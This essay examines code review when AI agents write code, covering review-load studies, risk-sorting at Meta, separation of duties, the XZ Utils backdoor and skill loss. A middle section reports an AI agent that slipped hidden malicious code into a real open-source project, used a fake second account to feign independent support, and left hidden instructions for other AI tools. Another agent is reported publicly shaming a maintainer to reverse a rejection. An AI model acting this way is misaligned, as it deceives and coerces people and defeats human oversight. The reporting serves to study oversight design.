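An average can hide many cursory reviews, though. Suppose ten reviews used to take an hour each, and now six take five minutes each and the other four take nearly four hours each. The average review time has risen by 57%, but most of the changes have barely been checked. Some of the extra comments may also come from AI reviewers, which 79.1% of the firms had adopted, although people still did most of the reviewing.

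Woodruff adds that firms that pay to track their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that the data includes bug reports but not outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code. The engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve such code.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports 2025 figures from Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics, covering more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. They had 9% more bugs but completed 21% more tasks, so they had about 10% fewer bugs per task. These teams may have differed from others before they had AI, a problem that Chen and Stratton's design handles better.

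### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a second group of economists, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), followed individual developers instead of firms. They combined GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared the two over the following 30 weeks.

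| Increase after 21 to 30 weeks | AI that completes lines as the developer types | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

People might take up a new tool just when they are about to work harder anyway. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on a paid GitHub subscription with no AI features. They found a short burst of activity but no lasting effect.

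The increase in releases is less certain than the increase in code. Releases increased by 29% for users of Claude Code and by close to zero for users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents, though the estimates for individual tools are imprecise.

Lines of code rose 741%, pull requests 65% and releases 20%, so most of the gain disappeared before a reviewer could see the code. Agents write long-winded code, and developers presumably throw a lot of it away. Review may account for some of the remaining drop between pull requests and releases, but so may testing or a decision that a feature isn't ready. The study didn't measure review directly.

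Demirer and colleagues summarize the pattern with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, it can't at all, just as extra car bodies don't let a factory build more cars without extra engines. An elasticity of 0.25 means that even a huge supply of code mostly can't make up for scarce human effort, whereas it largely could if the elasticity were above one.

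Their formula shows how little extra code achieves by itself. If a stage receives A times as much material as before and people put in the same effort, its output is multiplied by

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here 0.75 is the weight of the incoming material, 0.25 is the weight of human effort, and the elasticity determines the exponents. Twice as much code gives 43% more output at the next stage. Ten times as much code gives 59% more, as does an unlimited amount. If code and human effort both doubled, output would double.

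The economists call this calculation suggestive. They fitted it only to older tools that complete lines of code, and it underestimates how much agents, which can help with later stages too, increase pull requests. It also holds human effort fixed, whereas the firms in Chen and Stratton's data moved people into review. The economists assume that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it, unless a stage is fully automated, so their model can show how review might limit output but not that the review is worth having.

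Faster review would also leave other limits in place, such as how much new software people will use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from at most about 50,000 a month in early 2025 to roughly 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise, judging by the number of ratings they received in their first three months. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where customers may be asking for more features than programmers can deliver.

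### What reviewers at Meta and Microsoft report

Meta has the kind of queue that Tane and Monperrus expect. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of lines in the average change by a human developer grew by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer grew by 51%, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. Together, these increases mean roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, though the company does not say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

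In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Microsoft researchers Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at their own company and received 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Each survey question went to only some of the respondents. Compared with the time before AI-written code, 56% of those asked said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Among those asked about overly large changes, 60% said they had become more common, and 13% said less common.

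Review quality seems to have suffered too. Among respondents, 47% said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Pressure to review faster had grown for 42% and eased for 13%. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests). Another said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

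These answers conflict less with Chen and Stratton's data than they seem to. A reviewer who used to read a 200-line change in an hour may now spend an hour and a half on a 600-line change, so the review takes longer but is less thorough. A review that is less thorough than the reviewer wanted can still catch mistakes, and the survey found no clear increase in changes merged without a review that someone had wanted to give. Only about 9% of the developers who received the survey responded, and those with complaints about review may have been more likely to respond.

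Although 82% of respondents had already used AI for review, keeping up was still a struggle. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews faster and better, yet those who used it for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues think this is probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, not because AI causes the overload.

### Pull requests with no human reviewer on record

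The strongest evidence that people are skipping review comes from public projects on GitHub. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in projects that at least 100 users had bookmarked. Of these, 20,621 had no recorded review and another 7,625 had been reviewed only by AI systems, so 84% had no recorded human participation in review.

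That doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because GitHub records comments and formal reviews but not whether someone has read a change. A developer can ask an agent for a change, read every line and merge it without writing a word. In a project with one maintainer, there may be nobody to write to. The figure also appears to include unmerged changes, and nobody needs to review a change that its author has abandoned.

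The comparison with human authors is more revealing. Some of the projects had pull requests of both kinds, and the paper's counts for these give nearly the same result for each:

| Author of the pull request | Total | No review | AI review only | Share with no human review on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 9,616 | 2,781 | 3,939 | 70% |
| Person | 5,574 | 1,924 | 1,932 | 69% |

So these projects often had no recorded human review, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. When people did comment, 94% of their comments on pull requests by people belonged to the category that Duma and colleagues call human review, compared with 66% on pull requests by agents. Another 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed test.

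A recorded human review doesn't prove that anyone checked the code, either. Recorded reviews include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which a reviewer could write without checking the code. Duma and colleagues warn researchers against treating these records as a measure of human oversight.

Public projects are also a poor guide to how companies review code. Volunteers run many of them, and a project's owner can merge at will. A company is more likely to block merges that a colleague hasn't approved, and it may have auditors who check. This makes it harder to skip review entirely, but it also gives busy reviewers a reason to approve code without reading it.

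Companies can let human review lapse too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Newman et al., 2026) describes a mid-sized company whose management told its programmers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review grew accordingly, and AI review largely replaced human review.

### Is the bottleneck waste or a filter?

Review may be slow because good code is waiting for approval, or because agents are submitting worse code and reviewers are sending it back. Woodruff argues for the second explanation, attributing the gap between the extra pull requests and the extra finished work to reviewers catching mistakes. More revisions, more comments and a steady number of bug reports fit this account.

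These findings would also fit other explanations. The firms' pull requests rose by 35.7% and their finished tasks by 13.7%, so each task now takes about 19% more pull requests. Some of the extra pull requests may be second attempts after a reviewer rejected the first, but developers may also be splitting their work into more pieces, or asking agents for small improvements that were never on the task list. The extra comments may be about trivial matters, as many review comments were before AI. Bug reports might have stayed level without any review if agents' code was no worse than people's.

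Waiting for review doesn't by itself explain the missing output. If 27 changes enter the queue each day and 27 leave it, the shop finishes as much work as it would without a queue, only half a day later. Output falls if the queue keeps growing, if programmers can't start their next task until a colleague approves the last one, or if they spend their time reviewing code instead of writing it.

The time a change waits for a reviewer to open it is also wasted on either view, because reviewers can't find mistakes in code they haven't opened. A team can cut this wait by giving people more time for review, without asking them to read faster. In the rule for when a checkpoint is worthwhile, a longer queue raises K, the checkpoint's cost, and worse code raises p, the chance of a serious mistake. Agents may therefore be raising both the cost and the value of review.

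Better records would help settle the question. A company could note why a reviewer sent each change back, and whether the revision fixed a fault or only renamed something. It could also link outages to the changes that caused them, which would be more informative than counting bug reports.

An experiment would be even more convincing. The company could merge a random half of its agents' low-risk changes immediately and have a reviewer read them a week later, while the other half waited for review as usual. If the late reviewers found few serious faults and both halves caused about the same number of outages, the wait was mostly unnecessary. If the first half caused many more outages, review was stopping harmful changes before they merged.

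The test would need a lot of changes. Suppose one change in a thousand causes an outage without review, and review prevents half of these outages. With 10,000 changes in each half of the test, the company would expect about ten outages without review and five with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 changes in each half, it would expect about 100 and 50, which is unlikely to be chance. Few companies could run such a test quickly, but Meta's automatic system can handle 25,000 changes in a day.

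Chen and Stratton's November version includes a simulation in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries that companies will pursue the larger increase by setting targets for approval times, which would fall whether reviewers understood changes faster or stopped reading them.

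### Smaller changes, self-review and sorting by risk

One common remedy is to keep each change small. Kamalı and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers find fewer defects in large changes and take longer to review them. Some teams in the Microsoft survey block pull requests above a certain size.

Splitting a change doesn't reduce the total reading, however. At 200 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change takes ten hours whether it arrives in one piece or ten. The pieces are easier to understand, but the queue gets shorter only if people submit less code. Woodruff recommends generating half as much. A programmer who asks an agent for the plainest version that works, and deletes what the shop doesn't need, saves the reviewer more time than one who splits a bloated change into ten.

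Developers can also check their agents' work before asking a colleague to review it. Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies, apart from AI review tools, had helped most, and this one ranked first. About 41% had used it or seen it used, and 27% put it among the two most helpful. Explaining the purpose of the change to the reviewer ranked a close second. These rankings are opinions, and nobody measured whether either practice led to fewer defects or shorter queues.

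Self-review should help somewhat, because the author knows what the change is supposed to do and the agent can fix a problem at once instead of after a day in the queue. But 49% of respondents said authors were now more often unable to explain their own changes, against 26% who said less often, and an author who doesn't understand the code can't check it properly. Self-review also leaves the author's assumptions in place, so it can prepare a change for a second reader but can't replace that reader.

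Sorting changes by risk goes further, because it lets some skip human review. Meta's system, RADAR, first excludes certain code, such as anything subject to US rules on financial reporting. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident in the running product. Finally, a language model checks the code. It can approve a change only if it classifies every part, with high confidence, as belonging to a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding tests. Any change that fails a step goes to a person.

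By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes can merge before a colleague has read them. The system then applies stricter criteria to decide whether anyone needs to read them afterwards. For some routine jobs that Meta gives to agents, the limit is the safest 50%, provided the job has caused no incidents in the past 60 days. A person can still reject each of these changes during a short delay before it merges.

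RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes RADAR merged were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the usual rate. Its median review time was 35% shorter than the median for changes that people reviewed.

The safety figures are less impressive than they sound, because RADAR takes only changes that already look safe. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of the harmful ones. The other 90% would then contain 40% of the harmful changes, so their rate of harm would be less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's, even before any review. A fair comparison would have people review a random sample of the same low-risk changes. The figures do suggest that Meta can tell safe changes from dangerous ones fairly well,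 which is necessary for sorting changes by risk.

Tools can sort the parts of a single change in a similar way. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, which uses a language model to pick out the parts of a large change that need attention and rank them by severity, then checks the selection in a second pass. The researchers tested it on about 300 AI-assisted changes but left out any problem that a reviewer could not have spotted from the changed lines alone. The test would therefore have excluded the shop's mistake with the old invoices, and a reviewer who reads only the highlighted parts might never think to ask about it.

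## Oversight: an independent person who can say no

In the shop's calculations, a bad change is an accident that the programmer would want fixed, so a reviewer who spots it is helping the programmer. But suppose a programmer adds two lines that copy every new customer's address to a private account. The code works as the programmer intended, passes the tests, sets off no alarm and delays no orders. A coding agent could remove the two lines in seconds, but only the programmer knows about them and won't ask it to.

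Such a change doesn't have to be a crime. For example, a manager might want a checkout page that signs customers up for paid delivery unless they notice and untick a small box. The page works, and the manager and programmer are happy with it, but perhaps someone outside their team should refuse to approve it.

A reviewer who finds a defect catches something the author would withdraw once they understood the problem. Oversight also covers changes the author would defend, and it has to work before the change takes effect, whoever answers for it afterwards. It depends on four conditions:

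- Independence: the person did not write the change, does not answer to its author and does not gain from it.
- Information: the person can find out what the change does without relying on the author's word.
- Time: the person can study the change properly before it takes effect.
- Power: the person can stop the change, and can do so without being punished for it.

All four conditions have to hold at once. A change approval board is independent and can refuse a change, but its members often know too little about the code to judge it. A new programmer reviewing the boss's code may understand it well but not dare to object.

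An independent reviewer is also harder to get than a second reviewer. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software reduced their emissions only when it detected an official test. Employees who knew about this had reasons to keep quiet. The deception became public after researchers from West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads.

### Why companies ask for two people

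Accounting departments have long followed a rule called separation of duties, under which nobody can complete a sensitive transaction alone. The clerk who enters a payment, for example, cannot also approve it. David Clark and David Wilson helped bring the rule into computer security with a 1987 paper, in which they also pointed out that the rule fails if the two people collude. In software, the rule means that whoever writes a change cannot be its only approver. Some companies also prevent programmers from releasing their own code.

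Suppose one programmer in 200 would plant harmful code if they thought they could get away with it, and a company employs 20 programmers. The chance that it employs at least one such person is about 9.5%. If planting the code takes two willing people, the chance that it employs at least two is about 0.45%. This assumes that dishonest programmers don't recruit each other, that an honest reviewer would notice the harmful code, and that the author's and reviewer's accounts belong to different people. If one programmer controls both accounts, the risk goes back to 9.5%.

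Separation of duties also discourages people from attempting deliberate wrongdoing. Dropping a review may not change the number of accidents, but it could increase these attempts. So a company that has reviewed ten thousand changes without catching a thief can't conclude that the reviews achieved nothing. It is much less clear whether this deterrent works on coding agents, which have no job to lose.

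Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a security standard covering the path software takes from its authors to its users, includes a similar rule. Google proposed the standard in 2021, and an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation, now maintains it. The original version reserved its highest level for projects in which two trusted people had agreed to every change. Version 1.0 dropped this requirement, but a later version restored it as the top level for source code.

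SLSA calls for projects to show reviewers the full difference between the old and new code, which helps with the information condition. It does not require reviewers to spend any particular amount of time reviewing, so an approval counts the same whether it took four seconds or four hours.

The rule also depends on how many people agree to a change. If a programmer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, only one person has agreed. When GitHub launched Copilot's coding agent in 2025, it did not let the person who requested a change also give the required approval.

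### XZ Utils: a trusted maintainer was the attacker

XZ Utils is a file-compression program that comes with almost every version of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years when, in late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful patches. The next year, accounts that investigators later suspected were part of the plot complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023 Jia Tan could merge changes and publish new versions.

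In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version containing a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected computers over the internet. Most of the backdoor was in compressed files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code that other programmers could read.

Code review stopped none of this. Jia Tan no longer needed anyone's approval to merge. Collin was independent but had too little time, and the public code lacked an essential piece, so reading it alone was not enough. Review had even helped the attacker earlier, because Jia Tan's first patches were useful and reasonable to accept, and that record earned Jia Tan the power to skip review.

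Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March because remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He had not set out to review XZ, but he had the skill and patience to trace the delay, and the organisations that distribute Linux had the power to withdraw the release. The new version was still mostly limited to their test editions, so most computers never received it.

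With a two-person rule, Jia Tan would have needed either Collin's approval or a second false identity. An exhausted maintainer might well have approved a compressed test file that nobody could read. SLSA's rules on building software might have helped more, because projects that follow them record which source code a release came from. If the release had been built only from the public code, the attacker would have had to put the activating script where other people might have seen it.

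### The maintainer who refused an AI agent's code

In July 2026, an AI agent spent a day and a half trying to manufacture the kind of trust that Jia Tan had taken more than two years to earn.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran an exercise 122 times with several models to measure how well agents could break into simulated company networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. Customers do not normally use the models under these conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that went beyond the task, across ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations in nine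 of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it could get into the simulated network through an open-source project unrelated to the test. It sent the project a pull request with hidden malicious code. The same pull request contained a working bug fix, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), so a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have been satisfied.

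SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, drawing on a Reuters report, describes how Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent argued with Demir and altered the code, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who supported the change. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, which included a plan to delay this comment "so it reads as independent feedback".

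Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion because two accounts were against him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Neither Demir nor the maintainer met all four conditions alone, but together they did. Demir was independent and took the time to find out what the code did, but he could not close the pull request, while the maintainer could. The agent had to persuade somebody to merge its code because it had no permission to do so itself. Jia Tan eventually had that permission.

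Easy rewriting helped the agent, not the people checking its code. The Hacker News reports that the agent produced three versions of its malicious code, replacing each one after somebody exposed it. A refusal normally sends a change back for improvement, but here it gave the agent another chance to disguise the change with almost no effort, and the reviewers had to start again.

AISI's own oversight of the agents was weaker than the maintainer's. AISI could stop the agents, and it ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person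 almost 15 working weeks.

The test's design contributed to what happened, because faulty instructions in some runs told the agent that the intended solution was off limits. But AISI notes that agents also overstepped in runs with the right instructions. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes Anthropic calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic also found that newer models began the same attack far less often in replays.

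Refusing an agent can lead to retaliation even outside a test. In February 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting tool, rejected a pull request from an autonomous agent. According to Anthropic, the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to coerce him into reversing the decision. Larson (2026) notes in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that the maintainer was following the project's published policy on AI contributions. Project settings give maintainers the power to reject changes, but a maintainer who expects a public attack after each refusal is less able to use it.

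### Tired reviewers, automated limits and a second AI

An engineer could make three arguments for dropping human approval, but each falls short on a different condition for oversight. The arguments are that tired reviewers oversee nothing, that automated limits on agents do more than human approval, and that another AI could do the job.

| | Independence | Information | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
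| Tired reviewer | Usually | Available, but the reviewer doesn't read it | No | Yes, but rarely used |
| Automated limit | Yes, if the agent can't change it | Only what the rule checks | Needs almost none | Yes, for actions the rule covers |
| Second AI | Uncertain | The code, and whatever else people give it | Yes | Only if the settings allow it |

The engineer is right about tired reviewers. Rubber-stamp approval may do harm, because other people see the approval and assume that somebody checked. But a team can give its reviewers less to read. Suppose the shop has ten hours a day for reviewing 100 changes. Its reviewers can spend six minutes on every change, or two hours on each of the five that affect payments, logins or customer data.

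A dishonest author will then hide harmful changes among the other 95. Meta's automatic system considers added tests safe enough to skip human review, and Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in files that looked like test data. A company that sorts changes by risk therefore needs to consider what a change could do if its author were lying about it, as well as how often similar changes have caused accidents. It could, for example, send any file that people can't read to a specialist and check some of the supposedly safe changes at random. If reviewers thoroughly check one in ten, an author who needs only one harmful change has a 90% chance of escaping detection, compared with about 12% for an author who needs 20.

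When people can say in advance what an agent must not do, automated limits work better than a reviewer, who can get tired or be persuaded by a fake account. If AISI had blocked access to the open internet, no maintainer would have had to refuse anything. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped the agent from succeeding. AISI (2026) later wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

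Written instructions are a poor substitute for such limits. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for AISI, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added up to 16 clarifications to the agent's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they sampled, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

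The researchers then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. These rates are hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra usually said its surroundings were fake, and newer Claude models often suspected they were being tested.

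When Mythos 5 held back from an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. For some other models, the reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. This suggests that practical obstacles prevent some attacks, and that removing the obstacles would lead to more.

But an automated limit doesn't check whether the changes it allows are correct. If an agent has permission to edit the refund code, a rule about which files it may open won't catch an edit that sends refunds to the wrong people. Limits can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude models gained access to real computer systems in three other incidents because somebody had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. Someone also has to approve changes to the limits, because a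 limit isn't independent of a coding agent that can edit its own list of permissions.

A second AI would have time to read every change, so the main doubt is whether it is independent. Two copies of a model may make correlated errors when they look for defects. They may also be willing to do the same harmful things to finish a task, which matters more for oversight.

The AISI replays give some reason to hope that a model with no task to complete may judge an action better than the same model does halfway through the work. In one comparison, six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models. They also didn't test the models as code reviewers.

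Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model for thinking the maintainer was part of the test. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on.

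Reasoning like this can mislead an AI overseer that relies on it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A programmer who reads only an agent's summary of its own pull request can be misled in the same way, so both need to check what the code does.

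An author can also try to manipulate the overseer. During the AISI incident, the agent left hidden instructions for other AI tools to follow. People can be manipulated too, as Demir's doubts show, but he resolved them by running the code. A Claude model also helped him expose the code, which another Claude model had written. Demir decided what to examine and didn't have to accept its answer.

Finally, somebody has to control the AI reviewer. If the team that runs the coding agent can switch the reviewer off or rewrite its instructions, the reviewer isn't really independent of that team. The shop could give that control to a security team that does not answer to the programmers. AI could then check most changes, but a person on the security team would have to approve any change to the reviewer's settings or the agents' permissions.

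## Knowledge transfer and shared understanding

A security team can refuse a harmful change only if somebody on it understands the code. Programmers have traditionally gained much of that understanding by reading each other's changes. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls this a side effect of how fast people used to work. Senior engineers could read code faster than juniors could write it, so teams learned how their system fitted together without setting aside time for it. Agents now write code faster than anyone can read it, and a team that stops reading it also loses this way of learning the system.

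"Knowledge" can mean several things here. A new programmer at the online shop might learn from a reviewer's comments how to write a safe database query, a skill just as useful in the next job. Two programmers might both know how the refund code works, so one can fix it while the other is on holiday. The whole team might agree that an invoice is a permanent record, even if few of them have read the invoice code. A team can have one of these without the others. For example, ten excellent programmers may depend on one colleague who knows how refunds work.

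### How review spreads knowledge

Bacchelli and Bird concluded that review at Microsoft found fewer defects than programmers expected but had other benefits, including knowledge transfer and greater awareness of what colleagues were doing. Learning is hard to measure from review comments, because a reviewer who learns something has little reason to write it down.

In 2013, researchers compared the number of files each developer had changed with the number they had either changed or reviewed. The typical developer on Google's Chromium OS project had changed 24 files and reviewed 38. Some files were in both groups, so the developer had seen 43 in total, 79% more than without review. Review increased the number of files a developer had seen by 66% on Android and by 100% to 150% on three Microsoft products.

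But this measure also counts a file as seen when a reviewer approves it without reading it. The counts therefore show only how far review could spread knowledge. Researchers modelled reviews at Microsoft, Spotify and Trivago as communication networks and found that information could spread widely and quickly, but their method has the same weakness.

Evidence from Google bears a little more directly on learning. The company introduced code review early on, mainly so that programmers would write code that others could understand. Researchers reported in 2018 that programmers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Newcomers may need fewer comments later because they have learned from the early ones, but reviewers may also check a trusted colleague's work less closely.

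Czerwonka and colleagues found that comments from people new to a piece of code are less often useful, so existing knowledge also limits who can review. Suppose the shop has 12 programmers, but only three know the refund code. If each of those three can review four changes a day, they can handle 12 refund changes. If agents raise the number to 18, the other nine programmers can't take the extra six, because they would miss too much. Chen and Stratton found that review times grew longer after firms adopted agents. A company with that problem therefore can't solve it just by telling more people to review.

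The shop also has to choose between finding defects and spreading knowledge. A programmer who knows the refund code is more likely to find a mistake in it, but one who doesn't know it will learn more from the review. The shop could ask a newcomer to review some changes alongside an expert. This takes extra time now but eventually gives the shop a fourth person who can review the refund code.

Without that training, the group shrinks as people leave. Suppose each programmer has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. If only one person knows a part of the system, there is a 20% chance that nobody will know it by the end of the year. A second person who has really read the code lowers that chance to 4%, and a third lowers it to 0.8%.

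### Shen and Tamkin's trial

When an agent writes a change, even the programmer who asked for it may not know the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still learn while an AI helps them in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They did the research at Anthropic, and the result goes against the company's commercial interest because it sells a coding agent.

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that kept counting while other parts of the program ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and supply a complete answer. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, according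 to Anthropic, but had instructions to work as fast as possible.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which is much of a reviewer's job, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to solve them alone.

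Scores also varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
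| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The participants who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took no longer, so using AI doesn't have to prevent learning. But participants chose their own approach, and curious people may both ask more questions and learn more. The groups are also tiny, and two people's scores are weak evidence of how others would do.

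The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show what participants would have known a month later. It also used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which is much older than today's models. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require less thought from the user, but the trial didn't test an agent.

### Do people understand the code an AI wrote for them?

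Learning a library is a general skill, but a team also needs to understand its own program. Several later experiments have tested that understanding more directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website for a variation of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples.

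The agent's users built more accurate games in less time, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code, which they had to answer mostly from memory. They showed no clear disadvantage on questions about how the site would behave if a given piece of code changed, which is the most useful thing to know before editing it.

The students then had to add features without the agent. Students who had used it earlier did slightly better because they started with better code. After adjusting for the quality of the starting code, Balepur and colleagues found that these students did worse. An agent's good code can make up for some of the understanding its user lacks.

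*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared code that people had written themselves, code they had produced with a chatbot, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants each worked on short Java programs. The researchers then planted errors and asked the participants to find them.

| Code | Share of planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
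|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 minutes 3 seconds |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 2 minutes 33 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 minutes 8 seconds |

With the chatbot, participants spent about ten minutes less on programming but half a minute longer looking for errors, and they missed 20% of the errors instead of 11.5%. That trade-off is good for a short exercise, but perhaps not for refund code that a team will maintain for ten years. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One said that after the tests passed, any trouble was "a problem for my future self".

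Participants did much better on code they had produced with the chatbot than on code they had never seen. Even limited contact with code seems to help people find errors in it later. Reading a colleague's change might help in a similar way, but Oertel and colleagues did not test this.

Some of the advantage of writing code by hand fades quickly. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* reports a 2026 experiment with 55 students. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%. Remembering a line is also a crude test of understanding, since programmers can normally look at the code.

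Not every experiment found a difference. Oertel and colleagues cite one by Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21 participants, that found no major effect of AI on comprehension. In another, by Qiao and colleagues, 15 people using GitHub Copilot got more done in an unfamiliar program but understood it no better. Those who checked the results often understood more. Together, the experiments suggest that people learn less when they let AI do the work without engaging with it. However, most participants were students doing short exercises, and none of these experiments compared teams that review code with teams that have stopped doing so.

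### Cognitive debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, worries that a whole team can lose its understanding of the software it builds. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes students who were building a product quickly with AI. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unexpected parts of it. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain how the parts were supposed to work together or why they had made certain decisions.

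Storey calls this loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt", after "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is in people's heads, so a team can have a great deal of it even when its code is clean. The team has to understand enough between them to change the system safely, but no single person has to understand all of it.

Storey lists several signs of the problem:

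- Developers are reluctant to change the system.
- Changes have results that nobody expected.
- New colleagues take a long time to become useful.
- People lose track of who knows what.
- Only one or two people understand an important part.

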